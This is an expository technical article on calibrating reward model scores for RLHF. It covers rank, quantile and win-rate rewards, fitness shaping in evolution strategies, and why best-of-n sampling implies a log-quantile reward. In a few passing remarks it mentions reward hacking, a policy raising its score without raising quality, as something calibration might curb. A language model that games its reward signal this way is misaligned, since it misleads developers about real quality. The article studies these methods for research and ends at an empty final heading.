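# Rank, quantile and win-rate calibration of reward model scores

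## What is a calibrated reward, and why replace the raw score?

Reward calibration rescales the scores that guide a language model's training on human preferences. The scores come from a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number estimating how much people would like the response. That number has no natural unit. Calibration replaces it with the share of a fixed comparison model's answers to the same prompt that the response outscores, so a response that outscores three quarters of those answers gets 0.75. Different researchers have called the result a rank, a quantile, a win rate or a calibrated reward.

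The reward model is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer starts with a language model that has already learned from worked examples to follow instructions, collects human choices between pairs of its responses, fits the reward model to those choices, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. The language model is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. A frozen copy of the instruction-following model usually serves as the reference policy π_ref, and training penalizes the policy for moving away from it.

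### What the raw score measures

Most reward models learn through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns two scores into a probability of preference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores mean even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts r to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the training data never compares responses to different prompts, and only score differences within a prompt enter the formula. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that adding an arbitrary amount C(x) to every score on a prompt, even a different amount for each prompt, doesn't change the fit to the data. We therefore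 can't tell which response is better from a score of 5 on one prompt and 2 on another.

If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the fit is good, the spread of the scores has a unit, because the gap between two scores is a log-odds. In practice, the scale varies a good deal between reward models. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a study of imperfect rewards, normalises its scores for this reason, and *DARC* (2026), a method that combines several scorers, does so because they differ in both scale and offset. Some widely used reward models also learn from numerical ratings, with Bradley-Terry in a secondary role. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) used one of these, ArmoRM, in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*. Their best Llama model on one dataset raised the average ArmoRM score from about 0.15 to about 0.20. If that 0.05 gain were a Bradley-Terry gap, people would prefer the new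 responses 51% of the time. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with a baseline's, the same model's win rate rose from 11% to 57%.

### Where the scale enters training

The usual training objective, for each prompt, is to choose the policy π that maximises

E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

The first term is the average reward. The KL divergence in the second term is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses from π. It measures in nats how far the policy has moved from the reference, and the KL coefficient β sets its weight. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, describes β as the penalty for moving away from the reference distribution.

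This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes two steps. Rearranging the formula gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Substituting this for r turns the whole objective into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The policy has no influence on the first term, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments coincide, so the best choice is π = π*. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows what the objective pushes towards: the reference policy, tilted exponentially towards high scores.

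For two responses to one prompt, the tilt multiplies the odds of y₁ over y₀ by exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀))/β), so the arbitrary offset C(x) cancels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove the general lemma in *Direct Preference Optimization* that reward functions differing only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal policy. The spread of the scores does not cancel, so doubling every score on a prompt has the same effect as halving β on that prompt.

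Suppose the reference policy gives one of four equally likely responses to each of two prompts. The responses score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on the first prompt, and −5, 0, 5 and 10 on the second. With β = 1, the optimal policy barely changes on the first prompt, giving the top response 29% of the time instead of 25%, at a KL divergence of 0.006 nats. On the second prompt it gives the top response 99.3% of the time, at 1.35 nats, close to the maximum possible with four responses (log 4, or 1.39). The same β therefore regularises the two prompts very differently. No other single value fixes this, because a β small enough to change the policy much on the first prompt makes it put almost all its probability on one answer on the second. The average reward over both prompts is also more sensitive to the second prompt, where a single step up adds 5, while moving from the worst response to the best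 on the first adds only 0.3.

Wang and colleagues raise a further difficulty that arises even when the scores are correct log-odds. If people would prefer one response to an already good reference answer 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, most readers would see little difference between the two. With β = 1, training on raw scores still multiplies the odds of the better one over the other by about 10. Wang and colleagues add that a learned reward model probably cannot distinguish two such responses reliably, so the large shift is based on a noisy signal.

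### The definition

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, a framework for training models with a known sampling procedure in mind, give the definition that the term "calibrated reward" comes from. To compare a response y with another response z to the same prompt, record 1 if y has the higher score, 0 if it has the lower score, and ½ if they tie. The calibrated reward of y is the average of this record when z comes from the reference policy:

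u(x, y) = P(r(x, z) < r(x, y)) + ½ · P(r(x, z) = r(x, y)), with z ∼ π_ref(·|x).

Suppose a new response has a raw score of 0.35. If the reference scores for its prompt are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, it beats three of the four, so its calibrated reward is 0.75. If they are −5, 0, 5 and 10, it beats only two, so its calibrated reward is 0.5. A tie counts as half a win, so a raw score of 0.3 against the first set would give 0.625. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) gives the example of a raw reward of 5.0, which may be excellent on a hard input and mediocre on an easy one. Its method therefore ranks rewards only against others for the same input.

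Training on calibrated rewards has the same effect on both prompts in the earlier example. Each of the four responses has probability 0.25, and a response's tie with itself counts as half a win, so the calibrated rewards are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. With β = 1, the optimal policies compare as follows.

| Response | Prompt 1: raw score → probability | Prompt 2: raw score → probability | Both prompts: calibrated reward → probability |
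|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.1 → 21% | −5 → under 0.1% | 0.125 → 17% |
| Second | 0.2 → 24% | 0 → under 0.1% | 0.375 → 21% |
| Third | 0.3 → 26% | 5 → 0.7% | 0.625 → 27% |
| Highest | 0.4 → 29% | 10 → 99.3% | 0.875 → 35% |

The other names describe the same number. If a new response outscores 75 of 100 reference responses, its rank divided by 100, its quantile and its win rate are all 0.75. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) use "quantile" for the probability that a reference response scores no higher than y. They arrived at it from best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Matrenok and colleagues define the quantile reward as F_ref evaluated at the response's score, where F_ref is the cumulative distribution function of reference scores on that prompt. This gives the same probability. *Faster WIND* (2024), a faster algorithm for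 the same best-of-n problem, starts from pairwise preferences with values 0, ½ and 1 and averages them into a win rate.

The definitions differ only in how they treat ties, which the quantile versions count as full wins rather than half wins. This matters for a pass/fail reward but makes no practical difference for a typical reward model, whose scores almost never coincide. If the reference policy passes 30% of the time, a passing response has a calibrated reward of 0.85 and a quantile of 1, and a failing one has 0.35 and 0.7. Counting ties as one half keeps the reference policy's average at exactly ½ for any reward, because two independent draws from one policy are equally likely to beat each other. If ties counted in full, the average in this example would be 0.79.

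### Three properties

Calibration preserves order within a prompt. If y scores at least as high as z, then y beats every reference response that z beats, and beats or ties every one that z ties. Averaging over the reference responses therefore gives u(x, y) ≥ u(x, z). Each comparison is worth between 0 and 1, so u also lies between 0 and 1. However, calibration can give different scores the same value. Scores of 0.31 and 0.39 on the first prompt both become 0.75, because no reference score falls between them, and scores of 0.5 and 50 both become 1.

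Applying any strictly increasing function m to the score leaves the calibrated reward unchanged, because m(a) > m(b) exactly when a > b, and m(a) = m(b) exactly when a = b, so every comparison comes out the same. The function can differ between prompts, since responses are compared only within a prompt. Calibration therefore removes both the offset C(x) and the differences in spread between prompts. Balashankar and colleagues infer that the calibrated reward is more robust to how the reward model learned, as long as the model captures the relative preference between responses. Calibration removes errors of scale but not errors of ranking, so if the reward model scores a bad response above a good one, the calibrated reward does too. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that invariance to scale also makes reward hacking (a rise in score without a rise in quality) less likely, but the invariance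 alone does not establish this.

*DARC* uses a milder correction, ordinary standardisation, which subtracts the mean score on a prompt and divides by the standard deviation. This would work well for the two prompts above, whose scores are evenly spaced and differ only in offset and spread. It works less well when the shape of the distribution changes. If the top score on the second prompt were 100 instead of 10, standardisation would put that response at 1.7 and squeeze the other three between −0.7 and −0.4, while all four calibrated rewards would not change. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* standardises over each training batch, which puts different reward models on a common scale but does not equalise the prompts within a batch.

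When scores are continuous, the calibrated rewards of reference samples are uniform on [0, 1], so a tenth of them fall below 0.1 and half below 0.5. With no ties, the calibrated reward u is F_ref at the response's score. For any v between 0 and 1, let t be the highest score at which F_ref(t) = v, which exists because F_ref is continuous. A response has a calibrated reward of at most v exactly when its score is at most t, and a reference sample scores at most t with probability F_ref(t) = v. The calibrated rewards of reference samples are therefore uniform, whatever the reward model or reference policy.

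Language is discrete, so the continuity assumption is strictly false. Balashankar and colleagues note that results derived under it are reasonably tight when each response is improbable, as is typical of long answers. The assumption fails for pass/fail rewards, and Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate version of their method for rewards with few possible values.

Where uniformity holds, β has a fixed meaning. Balashankar and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's KL divergence and its win rate under the training reward model do not depend on the reward model or the reference policy. For the plain calibrated reward, their formulas give a win rate of 90% and a KL divergence of 1.3 nats at β = 0.1, and 99% and 3.6 nats at β = 0.01, on every prompt. Two calibrated rewards also never differ by more than 1, so training can multiply the relative odds of two responses by at most exp(1/β).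 Matrenok and colleagues say their method conveniently lets developers compare values of β across domains, whatever the original scale of the rewards.

### The average is a win rate

The win rate of a policy π over the reference, under a given reward model, is the probability that a response from π outscores an independent response from π_ref, again with half credit for ties. Fix the response from π and average over the reference response, and the result is its calibrated reward. Averaging over responses from π then gives the win rate:

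win rate of π over π_ref = E_{y∼π}[u(x, y)].

Maximising the average calibrated reward under a KL penalty is therefore the same as maximising the win rate under that penalty. This is a different goal from maximising the average score. On the second prompt, a policy that always produces a response scoring 6 has a win rate of 75%. A policy that alternates between responses scoring −6 and 1,000 has a far higher average score, 497, but a win rate of 50%. *Faster WIND* argues for the win rate on the grounds that common benchmarks use it to measure success.

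The identity holds only for the reward model that produced the calibrated rewards, and benchmarks use a different judge. Balashankar and colleagues trained against one reward model and measured win rates with a larger one, which agreed with the human choices in the three preference datasets only 76% to 78% of the time. A policy that wins 90% of comparisons under the reward model it was trained against may win noticeably fewer under such a judge, and fewer still when people judge.

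### How far real scores are from uniform

The same researchers tested whether an ordinary reward model's scores were already close to calibrated. They took a model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data (human choices between two assistant replies in a dialogue), picked 10 random test prompts, scored 100 reference-policy responses to each, and plotted score against rank. Calibrated scores would lie on the diagonal. On most prompts the points were far from it, and the distance varied from prompt to prompt.

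The sample is small, with ten prompts and one reward model, and the researchers report a scatter plot without a summary statistic. The result is still expected, since nothing in Bradley-Terry training pushes scores towards a uniform distribution. They call the reward model "miscalibrated", which readers could easily mistake for a claim that its scores are wrong. A reward model could predict every human choice with exactly the right probability and still stray from the diagonal, for instance because most responses to a prompt are about equally good and a few are terrible. The plot is good evidence that the shape of the score distribution changes with the prompt, but it doesn't show whether the scores are wrong.

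### Two neighbouring terms

"Calibration" more often refers to probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated in that sense if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A reward model can be calibrated this way too, since σ of a score difference is a forecast of a human choice. The two senses can give very different numbers for the same response. On the first prompt, the response scoring 0.35 beats three of the four reference scores, so its calibrated reward is 0.75. The winning margins are very small, though, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives an average chance of only 52% that a rater will prefer it. On the second prompt, the calibrated reward is 0.5 and the average chance is 40%. A calibrated reward of 0.9 also doesn't mean that the response is 90% likely to be good. If the reference policy nearly always fails on a prompt, a response with that reward may still be bad.

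In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) uses "quantile" in a second sense. He trains a reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each response by estimating quantiles, such as the value below which a tenth of the ratings would fall. Raters often disagree about a response for reasons that more data would not remove, and a single score averages out that disagreement. Dorka uses the lower tail to steer training away from responses that some people would find very bad. His quantiles are scores from the distribution for one response, whereas the quantile in a calibrated reward is a probability that locates one score among the scores of many responses.

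## How did evolution strategies come to rank their rewards?

Ranking rewards is much older than language-model training. It comes from evolution strategies, a family of search methods that Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel introduced in the 1960s and 1970s for problems where one can score a candidate solution but can't calculate how to improve it. In each generation, the early methods scored a batch of candidates, kept the best, and made slightly altered copies of them, so only the order of the scores mattered. Some researchers later rewrote the search as gradient ascent using raw scores, and ranks were then brought back to fix the problems this caused.

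### Moving a distribution towards better samples

Many modern evolution strategies keep a search distribution instead of a list of survivors. The distribution is usually a Gaussian over parameter vectors, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. When training a neural network, each vector holds all the network's weights. In each generation, the algorithm draws λ vectors z₁, …, z_λ, scores each with a fitness function f, and shifts the distribution to make the higher-scoring vectors more likely.

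Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, derive the shift from a gradient. Their starting point is the average fitness J(θ) of samples from a distribution π(z|θ), where θ stands for the distribution's own parameters. They estimate its gradient as

∇J(θ) ≈ (1/λ) Σ_k f(z_k) ∇ log π(z_k|θ).

The gradient inside the sum points in the direction that makes z_k more likely, and the fitness weights it. For the mean of a Gaussian, this gradient is (z_k − μ)/σ², so each sample moves the mean towards itself in proportion to its fitness. The basic policy-gradient method in reinforcement learning uses the same kind of estimate, but randomizes the actions rather than the parameters.

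Suppose a single parameter has μ = 0 and σ = 1, and the samples 0.5, 1, 0.1, −0.6 and −1 have fitness 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. With a learning rate of 1, the mean moves by 0.92. If the best sample had scored 1,000 instead of 5, it would account for over 99% of the step, and the mean would move by 100, even though every sample lies within 1 of the original mean. A learning rate of 0.01 would reduce this second step to 1.0, but it would also reduce the first to under 0.01.

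*Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) warns that extreme fitness values distort the gradient, which can make the search converge too early or become numerically unstable.

### Fitness shaping

The repair is to sort the samples from best to worst and weight them by position. Wierstra and colleagues call this fitness shaping. They replace the fitness of the k-th best sample (along with the factor 1/λ) with a fixed utility:

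u_k = max(0, log(λ/2 + 1) − log k) / Σ_j max(0, log(λ/2 + 1) − log j) − 1/λ.

The logarithm gives positive values to roughly the better half of the population, with the largest values going to the top few. Dividing by the sum makes these values add up to 1, and subtracting 1/λ from each makes the utilities add up to zero.

With λ = 5, log(3.5) is 1.253, so the numerators are 1.253, 0.560, 0.154, 0 and 0, with a sum of 1.967. Dividing by the sum and subtracting 0.2 gives 0.437, 0.085, −0.122, −0.2 and −0.2. These five numbers are the same for any population of five without ties. In the example above, the mean now moves by 0.61 whether the best sample scored 5 or 1,000.

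Subtracting 1/λ from each weight makes the weights add up to zero, which reduces noise. Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues (2011), in *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms*, illustrate this with a search over bit strings. If the first bit happens to be 1 in most of the good samples and most of the bad ones, positive weights alone will push it towards 1 for no good reason. When the weights add up to zero, the bad samples cancel that push.

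Wierstra and colleagues also ask that the absolute values of the utilities add up to 1, to keep the utilities separate from the learning rate. Their formula meets this requirement only roughly, since the total is 1.04 for five samples and approaches 1.21 in large populations. Other papers use different formulas. *Non-Differentiable Supervised Learning with Evolution Strategies and Hybrid Methods* (2019) replaces the 2 in λ/2 with an adjustable number, which sets how much of the population shares the lowest utility. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* gives the worse half of the population zero utility, then increases utility linearly with rank up to 1. Wierstra and colleagues report that, in their experience, the exact choice hasn't been crucial as long as it depends on ranks and preserves their order.

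### CMA-ES weights and centred ranks

The utility formula is a close relative of the one in CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), the best-known method of this family. CMA-ES learns the shape of its Gaussian as well as its position, so it can stretch the search along promising directions. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, gives its default weights as

w′_i = ln((λ + 1)/2) − ln i,

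with the positive ones rescaled to add up to 1. The new mean is the weighted average of the samples with positive weights. For five samples these are the best two, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the mean in the example moves by 0.63. The negative weights serve only to adapt the shape of the distribution.

This logarithmic curve has some theoretical support. *Diagonal Acceleration for Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategies* (2019) says that its positive weights are roughly proportional to the positive half of the weights that are optimal on a simple bowl-shaped function in very high dimension. Ollivier and colleagues identify those optimal weights as the average values of the largest, second largest and lower-ranked draws from a standard Gaussian. For five draws, the positive weights are 0.70 and 0.30 after rescaling to sum to 1, close to the CMA-ES values. On the bowl-shaped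 function, a search with the optimal weights is 2.475 times as fast as one that weights its selected samples equally. This is compatible with the finding that the exact shape matters little, because Wierstra and colleagues were referring to curves that distinguish good samples from very good ones, which equal weights don't do. *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026) keeps the logarithmic weights as its default and offers equal and exponentially decreasing weights as alternatives.

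Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, brought ranking to the training of neural networks for Atari games and simulated robots. They rank the returns (the total reward from each run of the task) before every update, and report that this removes the influence of outliers and makes the search less likely to get stuck in a local optimum early on. The usual version of this transformation, called centred ranks, replaces the returns with evenly spaced weights, from ½ for the best sample to −½ for the worst. A sample's weight is therefore the share of the other samples it outscores, minus ½.

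| Position among five | Natural evolution strategies | CMA-ES, for the mean | Centred ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.437 | 0.730 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.085 | 0.270 | 0.25 |
| Third | −0.122 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | −0.200 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Worst | −0.200 | 0 | −0.50 |

### What a ranked search optimises

Once ranks replace fitness values, the update no longer follows the gradient of average fitness. Ollivier and colleagues build ranks into the objective from the start in their framework, information-geometric optimisation (IGO). They point out that earlier researchers had derived their algorithms from average fitness and then added ranks as a heuristic for stability.

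When fitness is to be maximised, let q(z) be the probability that a new sample from the current search distribution has higher fitness than z. IGO gives z the weight W(z) = w(q(z)), where w is any non-increasing function, and averages w over the range of any ties. Setting w to 1 for q up to 0.2 and to 0 above 0.2 selects the best fifth of the distribution. Setting w(q) = 1 − q makes W(z) the calibrated reward of z, with the current search distribution as the reference policy.

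Each step increases the average of W under the new distribution while holding W fixed. If W changed along with the distribution, its average would never change. With w(q) = 1 − q, it would always be ½, because one sample from a distribution beats another from the same distribution half the time. IGO also follows the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by the KL divergence between the old and new distributions rather than by the change in their parameters.

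In practice the algorithm draws N samples and gives each one the weight w((r + ½)/N)/N, where r is the number of samples that score better. Ollivier and colleagues prove that as N grows, the update converges with probability 1 to the one based on exact quantiles. This needs a proof because each sample's weight depends on all the other samples. IGO reproduces the core updates of CMA-ES and natural evolution strategies when the distribution and step are chosen suitably, so with large populations these methods in effect optimise a quantile. The proof doesn't establish how large N must be, and Ollivier and colleagues suspect that it must be larger than the populations people normally use.

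The main benefit of ranking is invariance. Applying any strictly increasing function to the fitness leaves the whole search path unchanged, even with a small population. A search therefore works equally well on f and f³, and Hansen argues that this invariance allows an experimental result on one function to generalise to a whole class.

Invariance also limits what one can prove. The path is the same for f and for every increasing function of f, so a guarantee that the average of f always rises would have to hold for the averages of all those functions too. *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* (2012) therefore measures progress by a quantile of f instead of its average. If w selects the best fifth, the score that marks the top fifth never falls. Ollivier and colleagues prove this for infinitely many samples and infinitely small steps, and the 2012 paper extends it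 to steps of finite size. With a finite population, chance can still cause that score to fall.

Ranking also limits how far the search can move in one step. For small steps and large populations, the KL divergence of one step is at most half the squared step size times the variance of w. With w(q) = 1 − q, that variance is 1/12 for any fitness function f. A search on raw values has a similar bound, but it uses the variance of f, which can be arbitrarily large.

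The convergence results are much narrower. Ollivier and colleagues prove that the idealised search reaches the optimum of a linear function over bit strings, provided every bit starts with some chance of taking its best value. For linear functions of continuous parameters, they show that a Gaussian search that selects the best samples and weights them equally keeps moving if it selects fewer than half of all samples. If it selects more than half, its spread shrinks to zero and it stalls, so ranking alone doesn't prevent premature convergence.

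### What carries over to language models

The gradient estimate for a language model also multiplies each sample's log-probability gradient by a weight, so a developer can replace the weights with ranks in the same way. As in evolution strategies, an extreme score then can't dominate an update, and applying an increasing transformation to the scores doesn't change the update. The speed limit is closely analogous to the fixed meaning that the KL coefficient β has when rewards are calibrated.

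However, an evolution strategy compares its samples with the current distribution, while the calibrated reward compares them with a fixed reference policy. (Methods that rank a group of responses from the current policy are closer to evolution strategies in this respect.) A much improved policy outscores nearly every reference response, so its own responses all receive almost the same calibrated reward. An evolution strategy avoids this problem because it always has a best sample to learn from, however good the population has become.

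In exchange, a fixed reference gives a stable objective. A win rate of 90% over the reference policy means the same thing throughout training, whereas beating the previous distribution at every step doesn't guarantee overall progress. Suppose three policies each produce three equally likely scores: 2, 4 and 9 for A, 1, 6 and 8 for B, and 3, 5 and 7 for C. A beats B in five of the nine pairings, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. Training could go from C to B to A and back to C, with each policy beating the previous one. The quantile guarantee rules out such a cycle for evolution strategies that select a fixed top share, but it relies on the natural gradient. The general form of this gradient uses a matrix with p² entries for p parameters, or 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters.

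Evolution strategies also have a single objective, so one ranking of the population is enough. But with a language model, the scale of the scores varies from prompt to prompt. If a developer averaged each parameter vector's rewards over many prompts and then ranked the vectors, the prompts with the widest spread of scores would still largely determine the ranking. To avoid this, she has to rank responses within each prompt before averaging, which requires several scored responses per prompt.

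The last difference is that fitness in most of this work measures the real goal, while a reward model's score is only an estimate of what people want. For example, *Utilizing Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes fitness as an agent's average return over several runs of the task. Ollivier and colleagues extend IGO to noisy fitness functions, but they assume that the noise is independent for each sample, so that a large population averages it out. A reward model gives the same response the same wrong score every time, so its errors don't average out in this way. If such an error puts a bad response at the top of a population of five, fitness shaping caps its weight at 0.437, but that is still the largest weight in the population.

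## Why does best-of-n sampling imply a quantile reward?

Best-of-n sampling improves a language model's answers without training by keeping the highest-scoring of n responses from the reference policy. Only the order of the scores matters, so a response's chance of being kept depends on its quantile among reference responses. The resulting distribution has the same form as the optimum of KL-regularised training, and comparing the two shows that best-of-n maximises the logarithm of the calibrated reward.

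### The distribution of the winner

Suppose scores are continuous, so that draws never tie and the calibrated reward u of a reference sample is uniform on [0, 1]. The winner has a calibrated reward of at most v exactly when all n draws do. Each draw has a calibrated reward of at most v with probability v, independently of the others, so the winner does with probability vⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's calibrated reward, n·v^(n−1).

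Selection takes account of a response only through its score, so it multiplies the reference probability of each response by this density:

π_n(y|x) = n · π_ref(y|x) · u(x, y)^(n−1).

The factor n appears because any of the n draws could be y. That draw is then selected only if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability u^(n−1). With n = 4, a response at the median becomes half as likely as under the reference policy, and one that outscores 90% of reference responses becomes 2.9 times as likely.

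### Matching it to a reward

Training with a reward R and KL coefficient β has the optimum π_ref · exp(R/β)/Z. Since u^(n−1) equals exp((n − 1) log u), the best-of-n distribution is the optimum for

R = log u, with β = 1/(n − 1).

The constant also agrees, because Z is the integral of u^(n−1) from 0 to 1, which is 1/n. Training on log u with β = 1/3 would therefore produce the best-of-4 policy if it reached its optimum. Sessa and colleagues conclude that the choice of n sets the level of KL regularisation, with two samples corresponding to β = 1 and 101 samples to β = 0.01.

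Could the same policy also be the optimum for the raw score? Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for continuous scores this happens only when the raw score is already a log-quantile, up to scale and shift:

r = b + β(n − 1) log u.

Reference scores would then have a hard ceiling at b and an exponential tail below it. Nothing in reward model training favours this shape on one prompt, let alone on every prompt. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) shows that, under strong assumptions, best-of-n approximately tilts the reference policy by the raw score. In that approximation β depends on both the prompt and n, whereas with log u it depends only on n.

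### Why the logarithm mainly punishes bad responses

The logarithm is much steeper near 0 than near 1. Moving from the median to the top raises log u by 0.69, while moving from the median to the 1st percentile lowers it by 3.9. The same moves change the plain calibrated reward by almost equal amounts, up 0.5 and down 0.49.

The asymmetry arises because best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as before, but can make one almost arbitrarily unlikely. In a best-of-4 draw, a response at the 10th percentile is selected only if the other three all fall in the bottom tenth, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. A top response is selected whenever it appears, and four draws give it about four times the usual chance of appearing. Sessa and colleagues describe the log reward as encouraging a model to avoid bad responses more than to produce good ones, and they conjecture that this helps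 against reward hacking.

This describes the shape of the reward but not its strength. As n grows, β shrinks, and small differences near the top start to matter. Best-of-4 raises the odds of a response at the 0.99 quantile over one at the 0.9 quantile by a factor of only 1.33, but best-of-100 raises them by a factor of about 12,500.

### Win rate and KL divergence

A policy's win rate over the reference is its average calibrated reward, so for best-of-n it is

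∫₀¹ u · n·u^(n−1) du = n/(n + 1).

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) derives the same number by counting. The n draws and the reference response they are compared with all come from the same policy, so each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to be the best. Best-of-n loses only when the reference response is the best, which has probability 1/(n + 1).

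The KL divergence is the average over winners of log(π_n/π_ref), which is log n + (n − 1) log u. Integration by parts gives −1/n for the average of log u among winners, so

KL(π_n ‖ π_ref) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 4, the win rate is 80% and the KL divergence is 1.386 − 0.75 = 0.636 nats. Both numbers are the same for every prompt, reward model and reference policy, as long as the scores are continuous.

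### How close best-of-n comes to the best possible win rate

The win rate is the average of u, so the policy with the highest win rate at a given KL divergence has a density over u proportional to e^(u/β). The right reward for maximizing win rate is therefore the calibrated reward itself, without a logarithm. Balashankar and colleagues call this the identity transformation. It is exactly optimal for the ordinary win rate, in which each policy answers once, even when scores tie.

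Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, work out how far best-of-n falls short. Writing c for 1/β, they find that the optimal policy has

win rate = 1 − 1/c + 1/(e^c − 1),

KL = c · (win rate) − log((e^c − 1)/c).

Setting the KL divergence to 0.636 nats gives β ≈ 0.203 and a win rate of 80.4%, compared with 80.0% for best-of-4. The same calculation for other values of n gives the following.

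| n | KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-n win rate | Highest possible win rate at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.636 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 8 | 1.204 | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| 16 | 1.835 | 94.1% | 94.1% |

The gap is largest at n = 2, where it is just under one percentage point. It vanishes for large n because nearly all winners have u close to 1, where log u is almost equal to u − 1. The two rewards then differ by almost a constant, and adding a constant does not change the optimum. For small n, both policies stay close to the reference, so they cannot differ much from each other.

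The two policies have similar win rates but return bad and good responses at slightly different rates. Best-of-4 returns a response from the bottom quarter of the reference distribution 0.4% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the optimal policy. It returns one from the top tenth 34% of the time, compared with 39% for the optimal policy. A developer who cares more about avoiding bad answers than about the win rate might reasonably prefer best-of-4.

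Beirami and colleagues also analyse "rewind-and-repeat", which wins less often than best-of-n at the same KL divergence. It keeps drawing until a response passes a score threshold. If a share w of reference responses passes, the KL divergence is log(1/w) and the win rate is 1 − w/2. At 0.636 nats the win rate is 73.5%, because the rule treats a response that barely passes the same as an excellent one, but it needs only 1.9 draws on average. With a threshold that takes four draws on average, it would win 87.5% of the time, at 1.39 nats. Best-of-n is therefore nearly optimal for a given KL divergence but not for a given amount of computation.

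The optimality also applies specifically to the win rate under the reward model that selects the responses. Gui and colleagues use a true reward both to define preference and to select the best-of-n response, so this win rate equals the true win rate by assumption. With a learned reward model, the two differ. If a judge's ranking were unrelated to the reward model's, best-of-4 would still move 0.636 nats from the reference policy, but the judge would prefer its responses to the reference policy's only half the time.

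KL divergence is an imperfect measure of unwanted change. Gui and colleagues point out that policies at the same KL divergence can behave very differently. In their experiments, response length varied a good deal in ways that the estimated KL divergence did not reflect. They see it as an advantage of best-of-n that it limits KL divergence without estimating it, since a training algorithm that penalises an estimate may exploit errors in that estimate.

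In theory, training on u and training on log u should give nearly the same win rate at the same KL divergence. Balashankar and colleagues compared their calibrated training, using the identity transformation, with two methods that imitate best-of-n. Under a separate judge, their method achieved a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and a similar one on summaries of Reddit posts. The choice between u and log u can't explain much of the improvement on Anthropic's data, which probably comes from the training algorithms or from how the methods estimate quantiles. Balashankar and colleagues attribute it to the calibration step.

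### If the goal is the average score

In general, best-of-n does not come close to the highest average raw score possible at its KL divergence. Suppose one reference response in a thousand scores 1,000 and the rest score between 0 and 1. Best-of-4 returns one of the high scorers 0.4% of the time. At the same KL divergence of 0.636 nats, the policy with the highest average score would return one about 15% of the time, and its average score would be more than 30 times as high. Its win rate against the reference policy would be only 58%, because its other responses are hardly better than the reference policy's. Whether the higher average score justifies the lower win rate depends on whether the score of 1,000 reflects real quality or an error in the reward model.

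*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian et al., 2024) nevertheless proves that the two policies converge in a simplified setting. The reference policy draws each of m tokens independently from one fixed distribution, and a response's score is the sum of fixed token scores. The number of draws grows with length as n = exp(mδ), which matches a KL budget of δ nats per token. As responses get longer, the token frequencies in the winner approach those that maximise the average score within this budget. The proof combines this with a general lemma: if a policy stays within the KL budget and its average score is ε below the maximum, its KL divergence from the optimal policy is at most ε/β, where β is the KL penalty coefficient that produces the optimum.

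The KL divergence between the two policies, divided by m, therefore tends to zero. The total divergence could still grow, but only more slowly than the length. The number of draws is also much larger than in ordinary practice, since a budget of 0.1 nats per token on a 100-token response would require e^10, or about 22,000, samples.

The independence assumption is false for language, and Balasundaram and Rameshwar relax it. They obtain the same limit when each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens and the score is a sum over neighbouring contexts. An additive score suits goals such as avoiding repetition but fits poorly when one wrong step spoils a whole answer.

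Yang and colleagues also report a numerical result that they have not proved. For random reference probabilities and random rewards over more than 1,000 possible outputs, the KL divergence between the two policies never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000. The condition on log-quantiles may explain this. Their reward is the logarithm of a probability. If those random probabilities came from rescaling uniform random numbers, each reward would be close to a log-quantile plus a constant, the only case in which the policies coincide. The policies might agree less closely if the rewards had another distribution.

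### The link to identity preference optimisation

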